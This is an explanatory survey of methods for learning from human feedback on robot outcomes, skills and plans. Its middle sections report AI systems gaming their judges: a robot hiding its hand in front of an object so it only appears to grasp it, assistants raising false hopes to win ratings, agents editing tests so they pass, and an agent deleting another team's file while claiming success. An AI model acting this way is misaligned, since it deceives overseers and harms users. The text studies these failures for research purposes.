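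Some movements are harder to judge from a clip. A robot that lands a backflip on its feet can start another at once, while one that lands on its back may have to get up first. If the clip stops in mid-air, the judge's answer depends on how they expect the robot to land.

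## Feedback on the outcome of a task

With outcome feedback, a person judges a summary of a behaviour's effects. For example, a judge who sees the robot after its backflip, either standing or flat on its back, no longer has to guess how it will land. If $\phi$ is the rule that turns a trajectory $\tau$ into the summary $o = \phi(\tau)$, the verdict depends on the trajectory only through $o$. For the kitchen robot, $o$ might consist of the amount of tea in the cup, the cup's distance from Ana's place at the table, and the area of wet floor.

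### Ranking results instead of movements

The main argument for outcome feedback is that an agent needs fewer human answers to learn which outcomes people prefer than to learn which movements they prefer, because an outcome can be summarised briefly. *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a simulated robot hand. Ten numbers describe each grasp: the palm's position just before and during the grasp, and its orientation. Most people could say which of two attempts went better, though few could say which ten numbers are best. Pinsler and colleagues therefore summarised each result with three numbers: how far the object moved sideways, how far it moved vertically, and how much it turned.

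Their program learns one reward estimate for outcomes and another for movements. Both are Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from the values at nearby points and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. Learning goes as follows:

1. The robot sees an object and lists places where it could grasp it. For each place and each of three types of grasp, the movement model predicts the reward before the arm moves.
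2. The robot picks the combination with the highest average of $\mu + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ controls how much the robot favours options it knows little about.
3. The robot grasps and lifts the object, and the program reduces the run to the three outcome numbers.
4. The program estimates how much it would learn from a comparison of this outcome with another. It asks the person only if the expected gain exceeds a threshold.
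5. The program fits the outcome model to all the answers so far, which gives an estimated reward for every outcome, including those that nobody compared.
6. The program fits the movement model to these estimates, as if they were measured rewards for the movements that produced the outcomes. From time to time, it also adjusts the movements for each type of grasp towards higher predicted reward.

The last step links the person's judgment of the result to the movement that produced it. Without this step, the robot could score a grasp only after making it.

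The outcome model predicts that the person will prefer outcome $u$ to outcome $v$ with probability

$$P(u \succ v) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_u - \mu_v}{\sigma_*}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_*$ combines the noise in people's answers with the program's own uncertainty. If the estimated rewards differ by 1 and $\sigma_*$ is 2, the probability is 0.69. If more answers reduce $\sigma_*$ to 1, it rises to 0.84.

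Pinsler and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target from either side of a hilly landscape. Six numbers describe a throw and two describe its outcome: the distance from the target and the ball's initial speed. After 500 throws, the robot chose the better side 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a version that learned preferences directly over movements. In a shorter test of 200 throws, raising the threshold for asking a question cut questions from about 60 to about 10, while the average reward fell only from about 2.05 to 1.85.

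In the grasping task, the success rate rose from 58% to 89% over about 250 grasps, averaged over three runs. Pinsler and colleagues did not repeat this task without the outcome model, so the evidence that the summary itself helps comes from the throwing task.

A program generated the preferences from a reward formula with added noise, so no person judged any of these runs. For grasping, the formula rewarded lifting the object, penalised turning it, and also used the number of contacts between the hand and the object. The three outcome numbers given to the learning program leave out these contacts, so the preferences could strongly favour one of two grasps with identical numbers. The robot still learned, probably because a successful lift also shows up in the object's vertical movement.

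The researchers also designed the summaries by hand, which is a serious limitation. An engineer who leaves something out of the summary can't learn that people care about it, however many answers they give. The summary can include more than effects. The ball's initial speed is there as a rough measure of the energy used, and Pinsler and colleagues suggest that a summary could record how natural a grasp looks. But the engineer still has to know in advance what might matter to the judges.

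### Judging progress before the end

A robot that never completes its task produces no successful outcomes to compare with its failures. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) instead ask people which of two states is closer to the goal, which they can answer before the robot has succeeded. Their method, HuGE, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the answers into a closeness score for each state. The robot then returns to a promising state it has reached before and tries random actions from there.

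The robot learns how to move from recordings of its own runs, whatever people say about them, and doesn't treat closeness as a reward. If it sets out for the table but ends up at the sideboard, the program uses the run as an example of how to reach the sideboard. Wrong answers therefore slow the robot down but don't give it a false goal. The tea-making robot, for example, would return to the boiling kettle only to explore from there, not to keep it boiling for ever. When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to artificial answers, the robot took longer to learn the task but still succeeded.

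They also collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task. Thirty answers took less than two minutes on average, and the robot did better with them than with artificial answers. A real robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 answers over 6 hours, starting from five demonstrations.

However, somebody has to specify the goal before people can say what is close to it, so their answers help the robot reach that goal but don't reveal what the goal should be. False beliefs about the world can also distort their answers, as they can distort comparisons of clips.

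Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, replace the human judge with a program. It compares camera images from the robot's run with images from demonstrations, and gives each moment a progress score $p_t$ that is high only if the robot has passed through the stages of a demonstration in order. For a segment of $L$ steps that follows time $t$, the score is

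$$R(\sigma) = p_{t+L} - p_t.$$

The program prefers the segment with the higher score, and discards pairs whose scores are too close.

Subtracting the starting progress is important because, if the program added up the progress scores at every step, a robot standing idle near the end of the task would score higher than one that had just completed the first half. In a simulated cube-lifting task, robots trained on such sums succeeded in 32% of attempts, down from 44% before this training. Robots trained on the difference succeeded in 97%. Training on the difference also worked better on the other four tasks, by 11 to 30 percentage points.

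Segments also have to be long enough to contain some progress. In a task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, the success rate was 54% with segments of 100 steps and 71% with 150, but increasing the length to 200 made almost no difference. Because the program judged these segments, the result suggests that human attention is not the only reason short clips work badly.

In another test, Luu and colleagues used progress labels to train a large pretrained robot model on ten simulated household tasks, with five demonstrations of each. Its average success rate rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Training it to copy the demonstrations and its own successful runs raised the rate only to 64.8%, even though the researchers used the simulator's record of success to select those runs. Progress labels can therefore be more useful than knowing which runs succeeded, although the two methods also differed in how they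 trained the model.

Progress in this sense depends on how the robot does the task as well as on the outcome. If every demonstrator puts the cup on the sideboard before taking it to the table, a robot that goes straight to the table may score badly. Luu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each segment with several demonstrations and using the best match. They acknowledge that the method may still fail if a task requires the robot to backtrack or something blocks the camera's view.

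### Lucky results

A good outcome can follow a bad decision, and people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, with five studies in which students evaluated medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve the pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate.

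The students rated decisions more favourably when they turned out well, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. A patient's survival doesn't change whether an 8% risk was worth taking. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. In the gambles, the students also rated a choice higher when the rejected option turned out badly.

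This is less of a problem than it seems for an engineer who only wants to know about outcomes. If a robot spills tea on half its trips across a rug, people will see the spills and rate those trips lower. With enough ratings, the program can estimate the average result and learn to go round the rug. Rare accidents are harder to learn from. If a route leads to an accident 8% of the time, there is a 43% chance of seeing none in ten trips. If the risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in a hundred.

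A judge who understands the risk could object on the first trip. But Baron and Hershey's findings suggest that people asked to judge the decision, as they were in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study with clips of the delivery van, may still be influenced by the outcome. One precaution is to ask for their judgment before showing them the outcome.

### Results that only look good

OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a different failure. People watched videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges' verdicts were sensible given what they could see, but a real grasp and an apparent one looked too similar on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

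Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the judge sees only part of the state, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates the total reward on that basis. Write $G$ for the true total reward of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the judge's estimate. Then

$$G = G_{\text{obs}} - E^{+} + E^{-},$$

where $E^{+}$ is the amount by which the judge overestimates the run and $E^{-}$ the amount by which they underestimate it. At least one of the two is always zero. Ordinary training on the judge's answers maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, not of $G$.

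Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A judge who sees an apparent grasp is 90% sure it is real. A robot that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures are obvious. A second robot hovers in front of the object and always appears to be grasping it. A third grasps as well as the first but then turns the object towards the camera, which removes all doubt but uses time and energy worth 0.05.

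| Behaviour | True reward | Judge's estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hovers in front of the object | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grasps and shows the object | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours hovering when the judge can't tell it from a real grasp. If the engineer adds depth lines that let the judge recognise hovering but leave some doubt about real grasps, training favours showing the object, which is slightly worse than simply grasping it. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The robot doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training selects whatever the judge rates highly.

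Lang and colleagues proved that if the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Its true reward is lower than that of the best behaviour, but its estimated reward is at least as high, so the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. They also showed that a program given an exact description of what the judge can see and how the judge forms beliefs can sometimes correct for the missing information. In other cases, even unlimited feedback leaves the goal ambiguous.

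### Verdicts given too early

Some effects of a task appear only after the person has rated the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A customer may rate a shopping assistant highly because it led them to expect that a television has a certain feature, and discover only after buying it that the feature is missing. The rating depends on the customer's prediction, which the assistant can influence. Training on immediate ratings can therefore teach the assistant to raise false hopes.

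As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose simulating what happens next and showing it to the judge before asking for a rating. Assistants trained this way served users better than those trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in evaluations by people. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the method can help even when the simulated consequences come from the AI's own model of the world.

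These experiments involved advice rather than robots, but the same problem can affect any task with delayed effects. If a robot loads a dishwasher badly, the mistake may not show until the end of the cycle. The engineer can wait for the real result, which slows training, or simulate it, but then the judge sees only the consequences that the simulation includes.

### Results reached by forbidden means

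Another program, such as a set of tests for new code, often checks the outcome of a software agent's task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might edit the tests so that they always pass. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the AI security company Gray Swan says that agents often learn to cheat during training because they earn the reward for passing a check whether or not they have done the task.

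Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tracker rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

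These differences show that frequent cheating is avoidable, but even a low rate matters for an agent that often has the chance to cheat. If an agent has 100 chances a day and an independent 0.8% probability of cheating each time, it has a 55% probability of cheating at least once that day.

An agent can cheat on a task even when it understands what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on the research organisation's tests even though they could recognise that users wouldn't want this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports the results of a METR experiment that varied the instructions. The cheating rate was 80% both with the original instructions and with an added request not to cheat. It was 95% when the researchers asked the models to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These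 models were from 2025, and the best current ones cheat far less.

More checks on the result may not catch much more cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and tried several ways to detect cheating. Adding tests that the agents couldn't see improved detection only minimally, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. The UK's AI Security Institute has a language model review the agent's whole trajectory, including its reasoning. The institute counts going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules as cheating, so the reviewer needs to know what the agent did as well as what it achieved.

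### Side effects and manner

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A summary of the outcome that gives only the amount of free space would make this look like a complete success.

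Losing the file is a side effect, a part of the outcome that the summary leaves out. The engineer could add a check that no other team has lost a file, but outcome feedback would still give the agent no reason to avoid other damage unless the summary covered every kind the agent might do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. People may be more likely to notice and report a deleted file than a faked test, so these figures don't show whether destructive actions are more common than reward hacking.

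How an agent acts is harder to cover with feedback on outcomes, because even a perfect record of the final state leaves out near misses. If the kitchen robot can deliver hot tea sooner by rushing past a toddler, and it gets more reward for finishing early, training will favour rushing until an accident happens. An owner who objects to the near misses has to give feedback on how the robot moved.

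## Feedback on skills and on qualities of movement

People can give a robot feedback on a whole skill, such as a grasp or a trip across the room, or on a named quality of its movement, such as softness or step size, without judging every joint movement. For example, an owner who objects to a robot rushing past a toddler can judge the whole trip or ask the robot to move more slowly. Researchers have built methods for collecting both kinds of feedback.

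### Learning skills from mixed recordings

A robot that chooses each small movement separately will rarely hit on a useful sequence such as opening a microwave. It can learn such sequences from recordings, but a program that copies recordings also copies the bad ones. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, used feedback to tell the program which recordings to copy. Their method, SkiP, works as follows:

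1. A person labels a sample of the recordings as preferred or not. From these labels, the program learns to give any recording $\tau$ a probability $P_\psi(\tau)$ that the person would prefer it.
2. An encoder compresses each sequence of ten actions into a short list of numbers, $z$, which is the skill. A decoder turns $z$ and the current state $s$ back into ten actions, $\mathbf{a}$.
3. The robot practises a task by choosing one skill after another. The person compares segments of this practice, and the program fits a reward function to the answers.

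In the second step, the program maximises the average of

$$P_\psi(\tau)\left[\log p(\mathbf{a}\mid s,z) + \beta\big(\log p(z) - \log q(z\mid\tau)\big)\right].$$

The first term in the square brackets is high when the decoder reproduces the recorded actions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a simple bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$, so that most values of $z$ the robot might choose decode into sensible actions. The factor in front of the brackets depends on the person's labels. If the program gives a clean grasp a probability of 0.95 and random flailing 0.05, the grasp counts 19 times as much as the flailing.

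In the third step, the program uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but sums rewards for skills, $\hat R(s_t, z_t)$, instead of rewards for single actions. In the experiments, each segment contained five skills, which made fifty actions in total.

Wang and colleagues tested SkiP on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with 601 expert recordings and 601 of random movement. The first step took 120 labels, and most tasks then needed 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six tasks, the robot eventually did as well as one that had learned from the expert recordings alone and practised with the true reward. Without the 120 labels, it solved none of the tasks, even with the same feedback during practice. On five tasks, comparisons also worked better than telling the robot whether it had completed part of the job, probably because few skills complete any part of it.

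A program gave all of this feedback. Its task in the first step was also easy, because random flailing looks nothing like an expert opening a microwave. Telling good demonstrations from mediocre ones would be harder.

The first labels distinguished structured movement from noise, and the later comparisons favoured whichever segment brought the kitchen closer to its finished state, so neither expressed a preference between skills themselves. SkiP uses skills as the unit of learning, but the feedback concerns motion at first and progress towards an outcome afterwards. An owner could use the comparisons to show that they would rather the robot slid the kettle than lifted it, but the simulated feedback included no preferences of this kind.

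### Asking for softer steps

Relative Behavioral Attributes, a method from Guan and colleagues, lets a user watch the robot and ask for more or less of a named quality. For example, someone with a household robot might ask for softer, smaller steps at night.

Engineers first collect clips and rank them by each attribute. A program learns a function $f$ that scores each state for an attribute $\alpha$, and adds up the scores to get the strength of the attribute in the whole clip:

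$$\zeta(\tau,\alpha) = \sum_{s\in\tau} f(s,\alpha).$$

It fits these strengths to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula, where they replace the summed rewards. People now judge which clip is softer without having to say whether softer is better.

Next, the program learns a reward function $r(s \mid v)$, where $v$ is a list of target strengths. It uses the strengths of one clip as the target and treats whichever of two other clips is closer as preferred. If the target is a softness of 2 and a step size of −1, a clip that scores 1.5 and −1 is preferred to one that scores 2 and 1, because the first is 0.5 away and the second is 2 away. This stage needs no human answers, because the program can generate any number of these comparisons itself.

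The user then searches for the right target. For each attribute, the robot starts in the middle of the range, the user asks for more or less, and the program halves the remaining range. Three halvings are enough to find one of eight levels.

Guan and colleagues call this version RBA-Global. A second version, RBA-Local, skips the scores and learns to make the smallest noticeable change to the clip the user has just seen. Engineers can add new attributes to it more easily, but they have to find pairs of clips that differ by only that much, and what counts as noticeable is subjective.

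The researchers tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total, and compared them with learning from ordinary preferences between clips. For each task they drew 20 target behaviours at random and counted the answers a user would need to give. A trial failed if 500 answers weren't enough. The table shows each method's success rate and the average number of answers in its successful trials.

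| Task | Attributes | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Step size, softness | 100%, 3.8 | 95%, 5.5 | 100%, 85 |
| Lifting an object | Speed, instability | 100%, 2.8 | 70%, 12.2 | 60%, 160 |
| Changing lane | Sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind | 95%, 4.0 | 70%, 7.1 | 100%, 162 |
| Moving like a snake | Width of bend, compression, speed | 85%, 4.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 5%, no average |

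These counts leave out the engineers' work. To learn two attributes, RBA-Global needed about 200 clips and their order on each attribute. Scripts supplied the order in these experiments. People would need at least 1,250 pairwise comparisons per attribute to put the clips in complete order. In the walking task, each user saves about 81 answers, so it would take about 31 users to offset the comparisons for both attributes. A partial order may be good enough and would take fewer comparisons, and the engineers have to do the work only once.

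The method is also fairly coarse. Success meant reaching the right one of five to ten levels for each attribute. With levels five to ten times finer, RBA-Global's success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, though the rate with ordinary comparisons was at most 35%. Both versions performed worst at the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. The strength scores were still accurate there, so the main problem was the reward function, which sometimes left the step size unchanged when the user asked for a larger one.

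### Tacit and nameable preferences

Guan and colleagues base their method on the argument that people can put only some of their preferences into words. The rest are tacit, meaning that people recognise what they want but can't spell it out. A standard reward formula for a simulated humanoid covers its speed and the force it uses, and the robot learns to run at the right speed but in an unnatural way. Most people couldn't write the missing part of the formula, but they could say that the robot should take smaller steps. A method that accepts only choices between clips treats every preference as tacit and wastes what people can say. The learned reward function should handle the tacit part, such as how to walk at all, while the user sets the part they can name.

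Their experiments can't show how much of a person's preference named attributes can capture. Each simulated user wanted only a particular softness and step size, so the list of attributes covered the whole preference by design. The users also never had to decide what softness meant, because a script measured it by how fast the feet moved and landed.

In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested the approach with crowd workers, who watched pairs of clips of simulated robots and said which showed more of each attribute. For a two-legged walker, the attributes were speed, torso height, stride length, a preference for the left or right leg, and "humanness". A model learned from these comparisons to score whole trajectories on each attribute. A second model, of the kind that generates images from noise, generated movements with each attribute at the strength a user asked for, without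 retraining for each new request.

To check the result, Dong and colleagues had the robot show an attribute at three strengths and asked people to put the shuffled videos in order. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. People sorted the videos correctly 85% of the time when the model had learned from human labels, compared with 74% when it had learned from a script. Most of the difference came from the walker, where accuracy was 94% with human labels and 70% with the script. For the humanoid, it was 66% with both.

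Nobody gave the workers a formula for humanness, so they had to go by intuition. Even so, people sorted the humanness videos correctly 83% of the time. People can therefore ask for more of a quality they can't define, as long as they roughly agree on which clips have it.

Sorting videos by humanness doesn't show that anyone wants a humanlike robot, or that the five attributes include everything people care about in a walk. An experimenter could test the second point by having people adjust the attributes until they were satisfied, then compare pairs of clips with the same strength on every attribute. If people consistently favoured some clips, they would be responding to a quality missing from the list.

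### Where to cut behaviour into units

Skills in SkiP are always ten actions long, so a cut can fall in the middle of a grasp. *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance* (Zhang, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) instead cuts behaviour at meaningful points. An expert lists the relations that matter in a task, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball and whether the ball is over the hoop. This list is a scene graph, and the program starts a new segment whenever a relation in it becomes true or false.

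The program then looks for two segments that differ in a single relation. In the kitchen, it might pair a segment in which the robot holds the cup away from the table with one in which it holds the cup over the table. Since the robot is holding the cup in both, the answer gives information about where the cup should be. If no such pair exists, the program picks the pair with the fewest differences.

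In three simulated tasks with an artificial judge, this method recovered the true reward better than comparisons of whole trajectories or of random fragments of the same average length. It also beat a version that cut in the same places but compared segments in which all the relations matched, so both the cutting and the pairing helped. On two tasks with a real robot arm and six people per task, it again beat the random fragments. The participants rated the robot as much more intelligent with this method, at 4.5 out of 5 against 1.5 on one task and 3.8 against 1.5 on the other, but their ratings of the overall experience hardly differed.

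Zhang and colleagues point out that the relations in a scene graph naturally overlap with the features that determine the reward. The tasks are therefore a favourable test of the method, since it cuts where the reward is likely to change. The method is less useful to someone who cares how the robot moves between cuts, because two segments that differ in one relation may also differ in jerkiness. Viewers tend to see a boundary where an actor completes a goal, which supports cutting there, but they can also divide the same film more finely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different trainers probably have different scene graphs in mind.

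A scene graph can also help a program decide when to ask for feedback on a single action. Zhang and colleagues grouped states whose scene graphs had the same relations, and had the robot ask in groups where its predictions of the person's feedback were worst or where it had received little feedback. In simulation, the robot learned about as well as one that received feedback at every step, with only 1.6% to 8.4% as much feedback.

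Cutting in sensible places doesn't help if both segments look the same. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people compare 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, and the judges made more mistakes as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. The judges were the researchers, and their instructions spelled out what counted, such as standing upright first and speed second. So their mistakes reflect difficulty in seeing the difference more than disagreement about what was good.

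Christiano and colleagues asked people about the pairs on which several reward estimates disagreed most, which makes this worse. Mu and colleagues showed that, under simple assumptions about the errors in the estimates, this method favours pairs with nearly equal rewards. Suppose the estimates of the reward gap between two clips vary by 1 in either direction. If the true gap is 0, the predicted probabilities that a person will prefer the first clip run from 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 3, they run only from 0.88 to 0.98. The predictions vary more when the gap is 0, so the method selects that pair, which people also find harder to judge.

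S-EPOA has the robot practise a variety of skills before anyone gives feedback. It then estimates the total reward $R(z)$ that each skill earns under the current reward function, and scores a possible question by

$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the disagreement among the estimates and both quantities run from 0 to 1. A pair with no difference between the skills and the greatest possible disagreement scores 2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.7, so the program asks about that pair.

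In simulation, Mu and colleagues used an artificial judge that answered at random when two runs earned similar total rewards. The share of questions it could answer without guessing rose from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot, but only from 36% to 38% for a walking four-legged one. The test favours the method, because the new score is designed to increase the difference in total reward between runs, and this judge's errors depended on that difference. The researchers also answered questions themselves, 20 in each of three runs per method, and found the new ones easier.

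Easier questions may miss subtle preferences. If the current reward function doesn't account for noise, a quiet walk and a loud one earn the same estimated reward, so the first part of the score doesn't favour comparing them. An owner who wants quiet because a baby is sleeping might never be shown that pair.

### Guiding which skills a robot discovers

The robot in S-EPOA learned its skills before it received any human feedback. Methods that learn skills this way reward a robot for behaving in many distinguishable ways, some of which are useless or dangerous. Two methods from 2026 have people guide the robot while it discovers skills.

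In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask a person to watch a short segment of the robot's behaviour and either label it with a type, such as running or kicking a ball, or mark it as irrelevant. The program learns to predict these labels and rewards the robot for behaviour that the program can recognise as one of the relevant types. It still rewards variety, so the robot should learn several ways to run and several ways to kick.

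Hussonnois and colleagues argue that naming works better than comparing when there are many types. Let $p$ be the chance that a random segment is irrelevant, and let there be $k$ equally common relevant types. A request for a name is informative with probability $1-p$. To learn about a given type from a comparison, the program needs one segment of that type and one of another, which has a probability of

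$$\frac{1-p}{k}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{k}\right).$$

If half of all segments are irrelevant, a request for a name is informative 50% of the time, however many types there are. A comparison is informative 11% of the time with four types and 3% with sixteen. The calculation assumes that the program draws segments at random. It counts only information about the type, and naming the type gives no information about whether the robot ran well.

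Simulations of a point moving around a circular room supported the argument. Skills learned from comparisons covered the target areas much less well once there were four or more of them, while skills learned from names still covered them fairly evenly. Simulated labels also helped four simulated bodies learn behaviours such as running and backflips.

In the one test with people, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or three seconds each. They worked from still images of the point's path, which are quicker to judge than videos. Their labels differed from the simulated judge's 30% of the time. One likely reason is that the simulated judge rejected paths that ended just outside a target area, while the researchers often accepted them. They may have been giving credit for where the point seemed to be heading. If so, the name of a behaviour partly describes its apparent aim.

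Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, don't ask for names. A judge marks segments of 20 steps as good, neutral or bad, and the program spreads these labels to other states. It does so on a map that it learns from the robot's unlabelled experience, on which states that quickly follow one another lie close together. This is necessary because a robot that is standing and one that has fallen over may be in nearly the same position but very different in desirability. The program measures the distance from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and computes the weight

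$$w = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}.$$

A state at distances of 3, 2 and 0.5 gets a weight of about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. The program multiplies the robot's usual reward for exploring by this weight, so the robot explores more near good examples and less near bad ones.

A four-legged robot that was supposed to stay in the northern part of its world scored 1,333 with 40 labels from a rule-based judge. The score is the number of safe squares the robot visited minus the number of unsafe ones. Guidance written by hand scored 1,381, and one method without guidance scored −1,426. The labels worked less well in a task where the robot had to stay within a certain range, scoring 362 against 621 for the guidance written by hand.

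The map is based on the assumption that states close in time are about equally desirable. This is usually true, but an intact cup at the edge of a table can be broken on the floor a moment later. The program also gives every state in a segment the same label, so one bad moment counts against the harmless moments around it.

### Preferences that are not on the list

Most of these methods depend on a list written in advance, and a user can't ask for anything that isn't on it. If the engineers listed only softness and step size, an owner who dislikes the robot looming over visitors has no way to say so. The robot may even loom more as it learns to step softly, because the target doesn't include posture.

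RBA-Global needs a fixed number of attributes, because its list of targets grows with each one. RBA-Local has no such limit. Both versions can take an attribute as a phrase instead of a number, but Guan and colleagues used phrases only as another way to represent attributes the program had already learned. To add a new attribute such as looming, somebody would have to supply and rank new clips. The researchers also tried having a program find attributes without labels. It grouped similar-looking behaviour but didn't order it meaningfully, so for now people have to supply the list of attributes.

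A user may understand even a listed attribute differently from the engineers who defined it. If the engineers measure softness by the speed of the feet, they will disappoint an owner who wants the floorboards not to creak. Dong and colleagues collected rankings from many people, which avoids relying on one engineer's definition but averages over people who may understand the word differently.

Ordinary comparisons let people choose for any reason, including one no engineer has thought of. But they only partly avoid the list, because a reward function can't learn to penalise looming if its inputs don't include the robot's posture. Similarly, the feeding robot spilled food when its reward program had no information about the food. The good, neutral and bad labels that Luan and colleagues use also allow any reason, but the program has to infer whether a bad segment was dangerous, ugly or pointless.

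People who search for an attribute and don't find it know that something is missing, but when they choose between two clips, they can't tell whether the program has inferred the reason for their choice. The interface that Hussonnois and colleagues used for their test with people makes use of this by including a button for adding new types of behaviour, up to a preset maximum. But people can add a type only when they notice the need for it, and watching a robot that has never knocked before entering a room won't remind them to add knocking.

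## Feedback on subgoals and plans

An owner who wants the robot to knock before it enters a room has a preference about its plan, because a robot that enters first and then knocks performs the same two actions and ends up in the same room. By the test used earlier, a preference is purely about plans if the person ranks two runs equally whenever they have the same subgoals in the same order, regardless of how the robot moves or what it achieves. Many people care about the plan, but hardly anyone cares only about the plan.

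People can object to a plan because of its subgoals, their order, or a standing constraint (a condition that must hold throughout). The kitchen robot's owner may want it to check the table for space before bringing the tea (a subgoal), and to do this before it fetches the cup (order). They may also want it never to leave a hot drink within the toddler's reach (a standing constraint). The owner can fix a missing subgoal or a wrong order by editing the plan, but a standing constraint also applies to future plans. If the owner approves a plan that happens to respect the constraint, the robot cannot tell from the approval that the constraint exists.

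### Preferences as soft constraints

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) use one in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* to separate what the robot must do from what the user would like. Hard constraints define the task. Soft constraints are preferences that the planner should satisfy if it can, but may break if they require too much effort or conflict with something else. For example, a robot tidying a floor has to pick up every small object, but the order is up to the user. Engineers write the hard constraints in advance, and the robot learns only the soft ones.

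The method treats a user's wishes as answers to a fixed list of questions, which the researchers call sub-preferences. They used three for a simulated robot setting a table: whether cupboards and other receptacles should end up open or closed, how many of them the robot should operate, and in what order it should do the subtasks. The first concerns the outcome, and the other two concern the plan.

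To learn the user's sub-preferences, the robot shows two trajectories, and the user picks one or says they have no preference. Both trajectories complete the task, so the choice can't be about whether the table gets set. But if the trajectories differ in both the cupboards and the order, the choice doesn't show which of the two the user cares about. Pairs that differed in only one respect would show this, but the robot would have to ask more questions. Narcomey and colleagues instead trained a neural network to use ten answered questions together to estimate the probability of each option for each sub-preference.

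Each answer then defines a cost between −1 and 1 for the steps of a trajectory, and the total cost is the sum over the three sub-preferences. The planner can search for the lowest-cost plan among those that reach the goal. This avoids a problem with ordinary reward functions, which may reward a robot more for being tidy than for finishing the job.

The experiments tested whether the network could identify preferences, but not how well a robot acted on them. Simulated users chose a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{cost}(\xi)}$, where a lower $\beta$ means more mistakes. For example, if two trajectories differ in cost by 0.2, the user picks the lower-cost one 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 10 and 55% of the time when it is 1. A prediction counted as correct only if all three sub-preferences were right. The table compares the best network at each noise level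 with a rule that picks at random from the preferences consistent with all ten answers.

| Noise in the user's answers | Best network | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 90% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 65% | 53% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 22% | 7% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 17% | 6% |

Narcomey and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 1 as typical and their results as promising. But at that level the robot would get all three sub-preferences right only 22% of the time. If its mistakes on the three were independent, it would get each one right about 60% of the time.

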